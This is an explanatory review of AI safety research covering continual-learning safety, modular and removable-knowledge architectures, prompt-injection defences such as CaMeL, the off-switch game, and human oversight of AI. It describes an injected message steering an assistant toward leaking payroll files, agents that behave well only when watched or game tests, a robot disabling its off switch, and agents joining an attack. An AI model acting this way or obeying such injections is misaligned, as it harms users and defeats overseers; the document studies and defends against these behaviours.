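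Chan identifies two groups of methods that stop working when a model keeps changing. The first is the safety analysis in model cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. This analysis relies on benchmarks and on experts trying to provoke bad behaviour. The second is alignment training by reinforcement learning, including RLHF. Both are designed for a fixed model, happen before release and cost too much to repeat continually. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates each minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

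Making tests easier to run wouldn't fully solve this. A system that learns from everything that happens to it also learns from its tests, and may become good at passing them without becoming safer. Developers could avoid some of this by testing a copy and then discarding it, but the main system would still learn from users' feedback, which also works as a test.

Chan thinks classifiers and metamorphic testing might still work on systems that keep learning. Classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs already run after release, and ones that read its internal activity can take little compute. Metamorphic testing checks that a system treats equivalent cases alike, without needing an up-to-date list of right answers. Whatever the traffic laws are in 2030, a car should follow them the same way by day and by night. This test would catch a car that stops at red lights only in daylight, but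 not one that never stops at them. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

### Replaying old lessons

If an update makes a model forget its safety training, that is a form of catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have spent years developing methods to counter. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained a language model on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then trained it further on mathematics, film reviews or computer code, as a customer might, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

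Forgetting could be severe even when the new data was harmless. After ordinary training on school mathematics, Llama 2 7B complied with 66% of harmful requests, compared with 46% after training on code and 6% after training on film reviews.

The best method overall was Dark Experience Replay (DER). It keeps a small store of harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to possible next words. Later training then minimises

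error on the new task + λ × average of (current scores − stored scores)²

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. For mathematics, the store held only 250 examples. The table compares it with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's internal states close to the safe model's and stores no examples, and Lisa, an existing method for protecting refusals.

| Method | Harmful requests answered, clean maths data | Same, with 10% harmful data | Maths problems solved, clean data | Harmless requests refused, with 10% harmful data |
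|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 19.6% | 18.0% |

DER therefore preserved refusals very well, but it lowered the mathematics score by 2.8 percentage points and caused many more needless refusals, though the last column uses requests chosen because they sound harmful. LwF looks like the better compromise until the share of harmful data rises to 20%, when it answers 55.6% of harmful requests. DER still answered only 4.8% when the share was 30%. DER also cut compliance from about 80% to 7.1% on Mistral 7B and 4.0% on Gemma 2B.

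Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known older method, did much worse. It estimates how important each weight was to the earlier training and penalises changes to the important ones. After training on the mathematics data with EWC, the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests.

### Removing the part of an update that does damage

Another approach changes the update itself. An update is a list of changes, one for each weight. If *g* is the update that training would make and *u* is a direction of length 1 that developers want to protect, the projected update is

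*g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*

where *g* · *u* measures how far *g* points along *u*. In a model with two weights, let *g* be (3, 4) and *u* be (1, 0). Then *g* · *u* is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The part of the update along the protected direction is gone. The price is slower learning, because for a small step the new update improves the training objective only 16/25, or 64%, as much as the old one.

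Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* to protect general ability from safety training. Here (3, 4) would be the safety update and (1, 0) a direction that affects general ability. They found such directions from a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, recalculated them regularly, and tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 safety examples. They compared it with plain safety training, mixing in 10,000 general examples, averaging the old and new weights, and training only a small set of added weights.

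The summary figure is the average percentage change over ten tests of safety and ability, relative to the original model. After two stages of safety training, projection raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. These figures overstate the method's benefit. Plain training cut Qwen's correct answers on SimpleQA, a factual quiz, from 3.3% to 0.5%, while projection kept them at 3.0%. Because the average uses relative changes, SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement for Qwen, and more than the whole improvement for Llama.

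Some of the individual results are more convincing. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with plain training but stayed at 64.0% with projection, and its resistance to harmful requests was about the same either way. With projection, Llama also kept more of its ability to follow instructions, but its safety score on one set of conversations was 45.8% instead of 59.4%.

Developers can also do the reverse and protect safety training from later updates. A-GEM, another method that Alssum and colleagues tested, compares each new update with the update that would improve the model's performance on stored examples of refusals. It projects the new update only if the two conflict, removing the part that would weaken refusals. If (1, 0) would improve refusals, (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but (3, 4) stays the same because it helps with both refusals and the new task. When the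 new data was harmless, A-GEM kept compliance with harmful requests below 2%. When a tenth of the data was harmful, compliance rose to between 7% and 17%, probably because the harmful examples trained the model to do the opposite of the stored refusals.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

DER and A-GEM need stored safety examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by selecting which new examples the model trains on. They calculated how strongly each example would change the model's weights and trained on the 20% closest to the middle of the range.

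They also trained three models on four tasks in a row (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension), which is closer to continual learning. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models answered, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
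| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks in separate directions | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with a moderate effect | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection helped much less, so training on fewer examples explains only part of the benefit. The new method's lead over O-LoRA is less certain, because results varied widely between stages and runs. On a second set of attacks against Llama, though, the figures were 5.0% for the new method, 10.0% for O-LoRA and 27.8% for ordinary training. Performance on the new tasks was about as good as with ordinary training or better, but the new method needed 51% more computation.

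The examples that did the most damage were mostly innocent questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 54.6 for the moderate group. These models normally write at length, and Bach and colleagues think forcing them to be terse requires large changes, which also disturb their safety training. A filter that looks for harmful content would miss these examples.

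### Refusals as a measure of safety

The three experiments show that innocent training can erase refusals and that methods requiring fairly few resources can preserve most of them. They are weaker evidence that continual learning can be made safe. Here too, high refusal scores can reflect caution alone, so the figures for needless refusals and task performance matter. Bach and colleagues also measured truthfulness, which their method improved by three to four points, and Sun and colleagues included a test of stereotypes, but none of the teams measured whether a model's goals had changed.

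Replay protects only the behaviours that the developer stored examples of. If those examples are all refused requests, further training could change whether an agent admits its mistakes or stays within its permissions, even if it keeps refusing those requests. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly, is a reason to expect such unintended changes.

The experiments were also short. Even four stages of training are few compared with years of daily updates, and small losses add up. If each daily update removed 0.5% of the remaining refusals, about 16% of the original refusals would be left after a year. The training data was also fixed in advance, whereas a released system influences what its users say next and then learns from it. UK AISI's question of whether anyone can prove a limit on the rate of forgetting is still open.

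Methods that preserve a system's old behaviour are only useful if that behaviour was good. They would also preserve a flaw that the developer had missed, or obedience to a traffic law that no longer exists. The philosopher Quine compared beliefs to a web whose centre changes much less easily than its edge. Chan uses this idea to ask whether AI systems could hold basic values at the centre and let facts and local rules change around them, though someone would still have to decide what belongs at the centre.

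A method that preserves a model's refusals as it learns could also bring the risk closer, because it may preserve ordinary skills too. Catastrophic forgetting is a large part of why developers don't let released models keep learning. Companies already have strong reasons to stop models from forgetting skills, so outside researchers would add more by measuring how honesty and goals change over long sequences of updates, which customers are less likely to notice.

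### What current products learn, and what regulators test

For now, most of this concerns future systems. In June 2026, *Position*, a paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, described current language models as largely static. Products do remember things about their users, but they do it with stored text, which Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to a person with amnesia relying on a diary.

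Knoche considers two designs from Google researchers promising. Titans has a memory module whose weights change as it reads, and Hope extends this to most of the network. The largest Titans model he reports had 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion, both tiny by current standards. The cost of giving each user different weights is another obstacle, because companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights.

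The nearest commercial example in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) is Cursor, a coding company that updated its Tab model several times a day. Companies may also use continual learners internally first. The LessWrong post suggests they might sell only tested snapshots of such systems, so the public's version would stay fixed while the company's own staff used one that kept learning.

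Rules written for fixed models would fit such systems badly. Wilf-Townsend points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A model could start below that threshold and gain dangerous abilities through use. Responsibility would also be harder to assign. In his example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent, whose use caused the change, is the least able of the three to detect it.

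The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses. Regulators could require logs of what a system learns, or a new test whenever it drifts too far from the version they approved. Developers could keep the parts that learn separate from the parts that make the system safe, or check after each update that the internal mechanisms behind refusals are intact. None of these is ready for use. A limit on drift, for example, needs a measure of change that reflects how dangerous the system has become, and earlier work that Bach and colleagues cite found that a model can stay safe through small changes to its weights and then abruptly become unsafe.

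Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring systems after release, which the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires to some extent. Closely monitoring systems that adapt to individuals would raise privacy problems, since what such a system has learned may be mostly about its user.

Testing a model before release gives useful evidence if its weights are fixed, but that evidence is already incomplete for products with memory. Testers usually use an assistant with no notes about them, while a customer may use one with a year of notes. Regulators could ask for tests with realistic memories now, without waiting for models whose weights change after release. For those models, the most practical rule may be to treat each substantial update as a new release. The system could keep learning in a separate copy, but nobody would rely on the updated version until it had passed its tests.

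## Building systems from separate parts

A developer can separate the parts of a system that learn from the parts that keep it safe only if the system has distinct parts. An ordinary language model is a single network with billions of weights, and nobody can identify which of them produce its refusals or store its knowledge of viruses. Researchers use "modularity" for three different remedies, and evidence that one works is little reason to think the others do.

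| What the parts are | Safety claim | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units inside one network | People can understand a part by itself, or remove it | Experiments for removal, mostly hope for understanding |
| Separate models with bounded tasks | No single system needs broad goals or powers | Argument |
| Software that limits what each part may see or do | An attacker who fools one part doesn't control the rest | Reasoning about the design, and tests |

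### Looking for parts in a trained network

If a network were already divided into parts, an inspector could study them one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary training produces such divisions. They treated the size of each weight as the strength of a connection between two neurons, and used an algorithm to sort the neurons into clusters. Their score for the result is

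n-cut = Σ (weight of the connections leaving cluster *i*) ÷ (total connection weight of the neurons in cluster *i*)

A connection inside a cluster counts twice in that cluster's total, once for each of its neurons. Suppose a network has a total connection weight of 20 and the algorithm finds two clusters. If each cluster has a weight of 9 inside it and a weight of 2 connects them, the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If each has only 5 inside it and 10 connects them, the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters, and simple networks scored 10.2 to 10.4 before training, so on average about 86% of a cluster's connection weight led out of it.

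A few unusually strong weights can create clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained on ImageNet were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A medium-sized image network usually wasn't, unless its training included both dropout (switching off neurons at random) and pruning (deleting weak connections). *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same score, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan and colleagues could also train small networks to be more clustered, with little loss of accuracy.

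The score does not measure what the neurons do, so a cluster may not be understandable to people. To check whether it is, researchers have to run further experiments, such as disabling neurons to see what changes, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) does.

### Putting knowledge where developers can remove it

Developers can also create the parts themselves. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which region of a network learns from which examples. In the simplest version, the developer multiplies each weight's change in a training update by 1 or 0, depending on the example's topic and the weight's region. If training on a text about viruses would normally change two weights by (2, 5), and only the second is in the removable region, the actual changes are (0, 5). After training, the developer deletes that region.

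Cloud and colleagues did this with 20 virology-related words in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region at first damaged the model's predictions of general text even more than those of virology text. They repaired the model with brief training on general text, then retrained it on two virology texts to see how much of its virology ability came back. The removal had a real but modest effect. After the retraining, the probability the model gave to the correct next word was still roughly 17% lower on virology text, compared with 3% on general text.

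A developer could instead filter virology out of the training data, but filters miss some of it. Gradient routing partly compensates for this through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one part of a network, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. They think that once part of a network has learned something useful about a topic, it also helps predict related unlabelled text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text.

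In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to one part of the network, leaving a fifth of it unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 1 million. They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Their method slowed general learning by 5–6%. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. It took 50 steps after a standard unlearning method, which alters a finished model to suppress what it knows.

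One training run can produce several removable modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch these on in any combination, giving 16 versions of the model. They measured the ability that remained on a removed topic as the share of normal training an ordinary model would need to predict that topic equally well. With half the training data unlabelled, the share was 60% for their method and 85% for data filtering. Some ability remains partly because general language skills help with any topic. With full labels, the method closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but they haven't tested whether it still works after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

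All these methods require training a model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked on finished models with a mixture-of-experts design, where a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They added eight experts to each layer, trained hazardous knowledge into them while the original experts practised without them, and then cut them out. An unlearning step removed some of what remained. These are the results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, on a test of hazardous biology where guessing scores 25%:

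| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Added experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Unlearning step as well | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts reattached, then removed again | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Best ordinary unlearning method, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% |

Removing the experts accounts for only 20 of the 51 points that the model lost on hazardous biology, and the unlearning step accounts for the rest. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, but only a developer who still has the removed experts can do the fine-tuning behind that figure. Someone who downloads the public version has to train it without them. In the nearest test of that, training restored 60% of what the model had lost, even though the data contained no life-science material. The method still held up much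 better than ordinary unlearning, which lost nearly all its effect, but a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on the knowledge staying out of the model.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of services could provide general intelligence. He proposed looking at how people develop AI systems and what tasks the systems perform, rather than picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. Sotala (2020) defined a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history and engineering, but its job would end once it had translated the text.

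In drug development, for example, one service might propose molecules and another might predict which are poisonous, while a chemist decides which to make. No service needs a plan for the whole project, and none has an obvious use for money or influence after its task is done. This argument is about incentives, and experiments could hardly settle it until such advanced services exist.

However, limiting an agent's task doesn't necessarily limit how the agent pursues it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents each had only a test to complete, but many still joined the attack on Hugging Face. Today's language models also differ from the services in the drug example, because developers train one general system and then give it narrow jobs. Instructions and permissions set the limits, but the model is still capable of much more.

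Some customers will also want something services don't offer, such as a single open-ended agent that makes money with hardly any supervision. Supporters of services can reply that society doesn't need such agents for its productive work, so it would lose little by restricting them. The restrictions would have to come from regulation, since buyers wouldn't adopt them voluntarily.

### One email, two models

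Permissions are more dependable when software enforces them than when a model has to keep track of them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) suggested resisting prompt injection with two models, one that acts and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a system from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a plan much like the following one.

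Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the team's message channel and email him "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker has posted a message there, giving her own address as Bob's and telling the assistant to send her the payroll file.

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, gets Bob's address from the messages and sends the email.
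2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and tags them as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the messages. It has no tools, and the program accepts only an address from it. If the attacker fools it, it returns her address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags for its source and for who may read it. The planning model never sees the messages.
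5. Before the email goes out, a security rule checks the recipient, the content and the tags. The system can then send the email, block it or, as TechSpot describes, ask the user to confirm.

The instruction about the payroll file fails because no step in the program sends that file. The false address reaches the last step, where only the tags can stop it. With two models but no tags, the attacker would have received the email.

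Bob's real address comes from the same channel and carries the same tag, so a strict rule would block the legitimate email too. Asking the user solves this only if the user checks the address carefully.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL claims provable security. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) clarifies what such a proof can guarantee by comparing an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. By this standard, an injection against a two-model agent can make an answer wrong but can't add an action, however persuasive the attack is. This is an advantage over training a model to resist attacks, since adaptive attacks have beaten twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

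Wrong answers from the reading model can still do harm. If it drafts a reply, an attacker can make the draft carry private data, or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, some of whose features make it hard to give strong guarantees about how data flows. CaMeL's protection also depends on the user's request and the planning model being trustworthy. CaMeL protects an assistant from outsiders, but a planning model with bad goals could still write a harmful plan.

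How much separation reduces a system's usefulness depends on the task. *Design Patterns* predicts almost no loss for most email tasks, because an assistant shouldn't take new instructions from untrusted messages anyway. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that designs of this kind often make agents less useful and need a lot of engineering for each task. Both can be right, because some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. A programmer looking for a bug, for example, has to read the code before deciding what to do next. *Twin Agent* therefore lets one agent explore untrusted material and pass hints to another that acts. It reports high usefulness and successful protection against injections on programming and office tasks. But the hints are a channel between the two agents, so their length affects both how useful the system is and how open it is to attack.

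### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

Suppose a company has two agents that share an office calendar. One can read confidential files but can't contact anyone outside the company, and the other can email outsiders but can't open the files. If the first agent writes a customer's bank details into a calendar entry and the second emails the day's entries to a visitor, the details leave the company even though neither agent has broken its rule.

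Tags would catch that leak if they followed the data into the calendar, but a plan can also leak information without sending any confidential data. For example, a plan might read the highest price a firm will pay, then tell the seller "yes" if it is above £500,000 and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the plan, so neither has a confidential tag, but the seller still learns something about the price. Twenty well-chosen questions like this would reveal any price up to £1 million to the nearest pound. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* identifies this gap in systems whose tags follow the data but not the decisions based on it.

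Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that security depends on the whole execution of a plan, so checking each step separately isn't enough. Their program, CaMeLoT, works out the possible sequences of steps in a plan before any tool runs, then checks them against rules, such as a ban on disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a sequence breaks a rule, the program sends it to the planning model with a request for a new plan. CaMeLoT also rejects some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

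This works well for dangers that someone has thought of and written down as a rule. It wouldn't help with the calendar if each agent followed its own plan and nobody checked the two plans together. Testing every pair of parts also takes much more work as a system grows, since 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950, and some failures occur only when three or more parts interact.

### What separation costs, and what it makes easier

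Many machine-learning researchers expect systems trained as a whole to outperform systems assembled from separate parts. A designer who separates two parts has to decide in advance what may pass between them, whereas training can find useful connections that nobody would have thought of. Evidence from models with removable knowledge only mildly supports this expectation. Jin and colleagues' public version of Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points below the original on MMLU before fine-tuning, while Roland and colleagues' model did nearly as well as an ordinary one on general text. Such losses may be acceptable if the alternative is not to release the model at all.

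Knowledge also doesn't divide neatly into safe and dangerous topics. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57–75% of the marks the model lost, so someone who needs the model for medicine would notice the loss. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

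Motives may be harder to isolate than topics, but Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate them in a very simple setting. Their agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and could end at a diamond, which they wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. The trainers could only sometimes see which one it reached, and the agent could tell when they would. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when watched and to go to nearby ghosts when not. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the two behaviours into separate modules and switched off the ghost module, and the agent then headed for diamonds even when unwatched. With 5% of squares under oversight, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. This is the most interesting result for anyone worried about deceptive AI, but as in CoinRun, the researchers knew in advance what to separate. Doing the same with a deceptive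 language model would first require reliable examples of the deception.

Modularity could also make systems more capable. A company can give a modular agent a new tool or a better reading model without retraining the rest, so its abilities may grow faster than those of a system trained as a whole. This claim also rests on argument rather than measurement. A more concrete drawback is that removable modules make dangerous knowledge easier to keep. A developer who would otherwise have filtered it out may now include it in a full version for approved customers, and anyone who steals that version gets the dangerous knowledge too.

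Industry will probably develop much of this modularity on its own. Mixture-of-experts designs save computing power, and companies can't sell assistants with access to email and bank accounts until they can limit prompt injection. Companies have less reason to develop removable knowledge, and Roland and colleagues warn that frontier developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity. Outside researchers could therefore contribute most by testing whether someone can deliberately restore removed knowledge, and by looking for parts that pass their own tests but cause harm when combined.

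## How people and AI systems work together

Critch gives human-robot interaction 6 out of 10 for existential safety and out-of-distribution robustness 1, even though a robot that misjudges an unfamiliar situation seems more dangerous than one that is awkward to work with. He thinks AI would be better for the world if most AI researchers moved into human-robot interaction, because they would have to think more often about real people's desires, values and vulnerabilities. He puts the chance of such a shift above 1% if 100 more researchers made it their goal. He also gives the field 7 out of 10 for what it teaches. A person working with a robot can't consciously follow everything it senses and does, and Critch expects humanity to be in the same position with its future AI systems.

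These reasons for researchers to join the field would hold even if its findings were useless, since a student could learn to notice users' weaknesses from a failed experiment. Critch gives preference learning only 1 out of 10 because of its commercial uses, and companies could use findings about interaction the same way. His argument about release dates also applies, since a robot that is easy to work with will sell sooner. His reasons therefore support the field's habits of mind much more than its results.

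Three other arguments do depend on the results. People can oversee an AI system only if they can judge what it shows them. A system meant to serve people has to work out what they want, largely from what they do. Safety training uses human judgement, so errors in that judgement affect the trained system, as Irving and Askell argued in 2019.

### Why a robot might keep its off switch

Assistance games are a mathematical model of how a system could learn what someone wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines one as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The robot has to learn this from the person's actions.

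*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 5 points to the owner, and a 20% chance that she needs them, in which case losing them is worth -10 points.

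| What the robot does | If the papers are rubbish | If she needs them | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them out | +5 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and she decides correctly | +5 | 0 | 4 |

Asking is worth 2 points more than acting because the owner stops the robot only when its plan would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out well or badly.

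Real people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e* whether or not she needs the papers, asking is worth

4(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 4 − 6*e*

The robot should therefore ask only if *e* is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty being well founded, because the robot is hardest to correct when it is confidently wrong, which is also when correction matters most. Suppose the robot wrongly puts the chance that the papers are rubbish at 99%. By its own estimate, acting is worth 4.85 points, and asking is better only if the owner is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the robot throws the papers out without asking. If the real chance is still 80%, she loses an average of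 1.7 points compared with being asked.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain defers so much that it is hardly useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational person, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but these studies show that it isn't sufficient. The original game also assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out whether she needs the papers, and then decide for itself.

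Researchers have since made assistance games more realistic. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used small grid worlds and described the goal with about ten numbers or fewer, whereas its Minecraft-like game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to do at least about 63% as well as the best pair of strategies. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. But cooperating well in these games doesn't show that the assistant would accept being switched off.

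The off-switch argument also depends on how often people decide wrongly, which experiments can measure.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

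Teams did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Results included | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text | +0.19 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because there were only 34 such results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

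How well people and AI work together may depend on which of them is better at the task. In one set of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In over 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

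The average loss is less certain than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in studies from 2022–23. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because each team is compared with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher in the experiment, and that higher score may be partly luck.

A newer review of generative AI, however, found that teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, of which 171 results allowed this comparison (*g* = −0.35). Teams still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They performed better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the review can't show that dividing the work caused this. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30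 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong.

Medical trials have had similar results. In three randomised trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, a doctor with an AI model didn't necessarily do better than the model alone. In the earliest trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

However, a human reviewer can make an AI system safer even while making it less accurate. Suppose the system makes 50 ordinary mistakes and one disastrous mistake in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer adds 20 ordinary mistakes by overruling good decisions but has an even chance of catching the disaster. If an ordinary mistake does 1 point of harm and the disaster does 200, the reviewer lowers the expected harm from 250 points to 170. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare,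 serious errors.

Neither review can show how often people prevent such errors. *Confirmation bias* describes one discouraging study in which teams of people and AI did no better than AI alone on unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks. Agents that ask for help need good answers most in unfamiliar cases.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

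In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested whether 46 physicians in dermatology would follow wrong advice from an AI system, which is an error of commission. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw the AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

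In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians' doubts about their own answers may have influenced both how they rated the sources and whether they changed their minds. But the results suggest that evidence that looks relevant can make a wrong answer much harder to reject.

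The measured rate of automation bias depends on which decisions researchers count in the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% in pathology, because experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. By the same measure, the rate for the physicians in Chanda's study would be only about 2%, or 17 of 736 decisions. But in only 48 of those decisions was a physician right at first and then given wrong advice, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 35% of these cases. The second rate is more useful for judging oversight, because oversight matters only when the system is wrong.

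Some of the evidence on automation bias may not apply to experts at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker bias or none.

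Design can reduce over-reliance on AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it helps to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, and explanations help when checking an answer is easier than working it out. But in a trial that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review, suggests why explanations don't always help. They were associated with better teamwork when people learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse teamwork when people didn't.

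Raters can make the same mistakes during safety training, so designs that help them reject convincing but wrong answers are useful even in rating tools that customers never see.

### Approving what agents do

An agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

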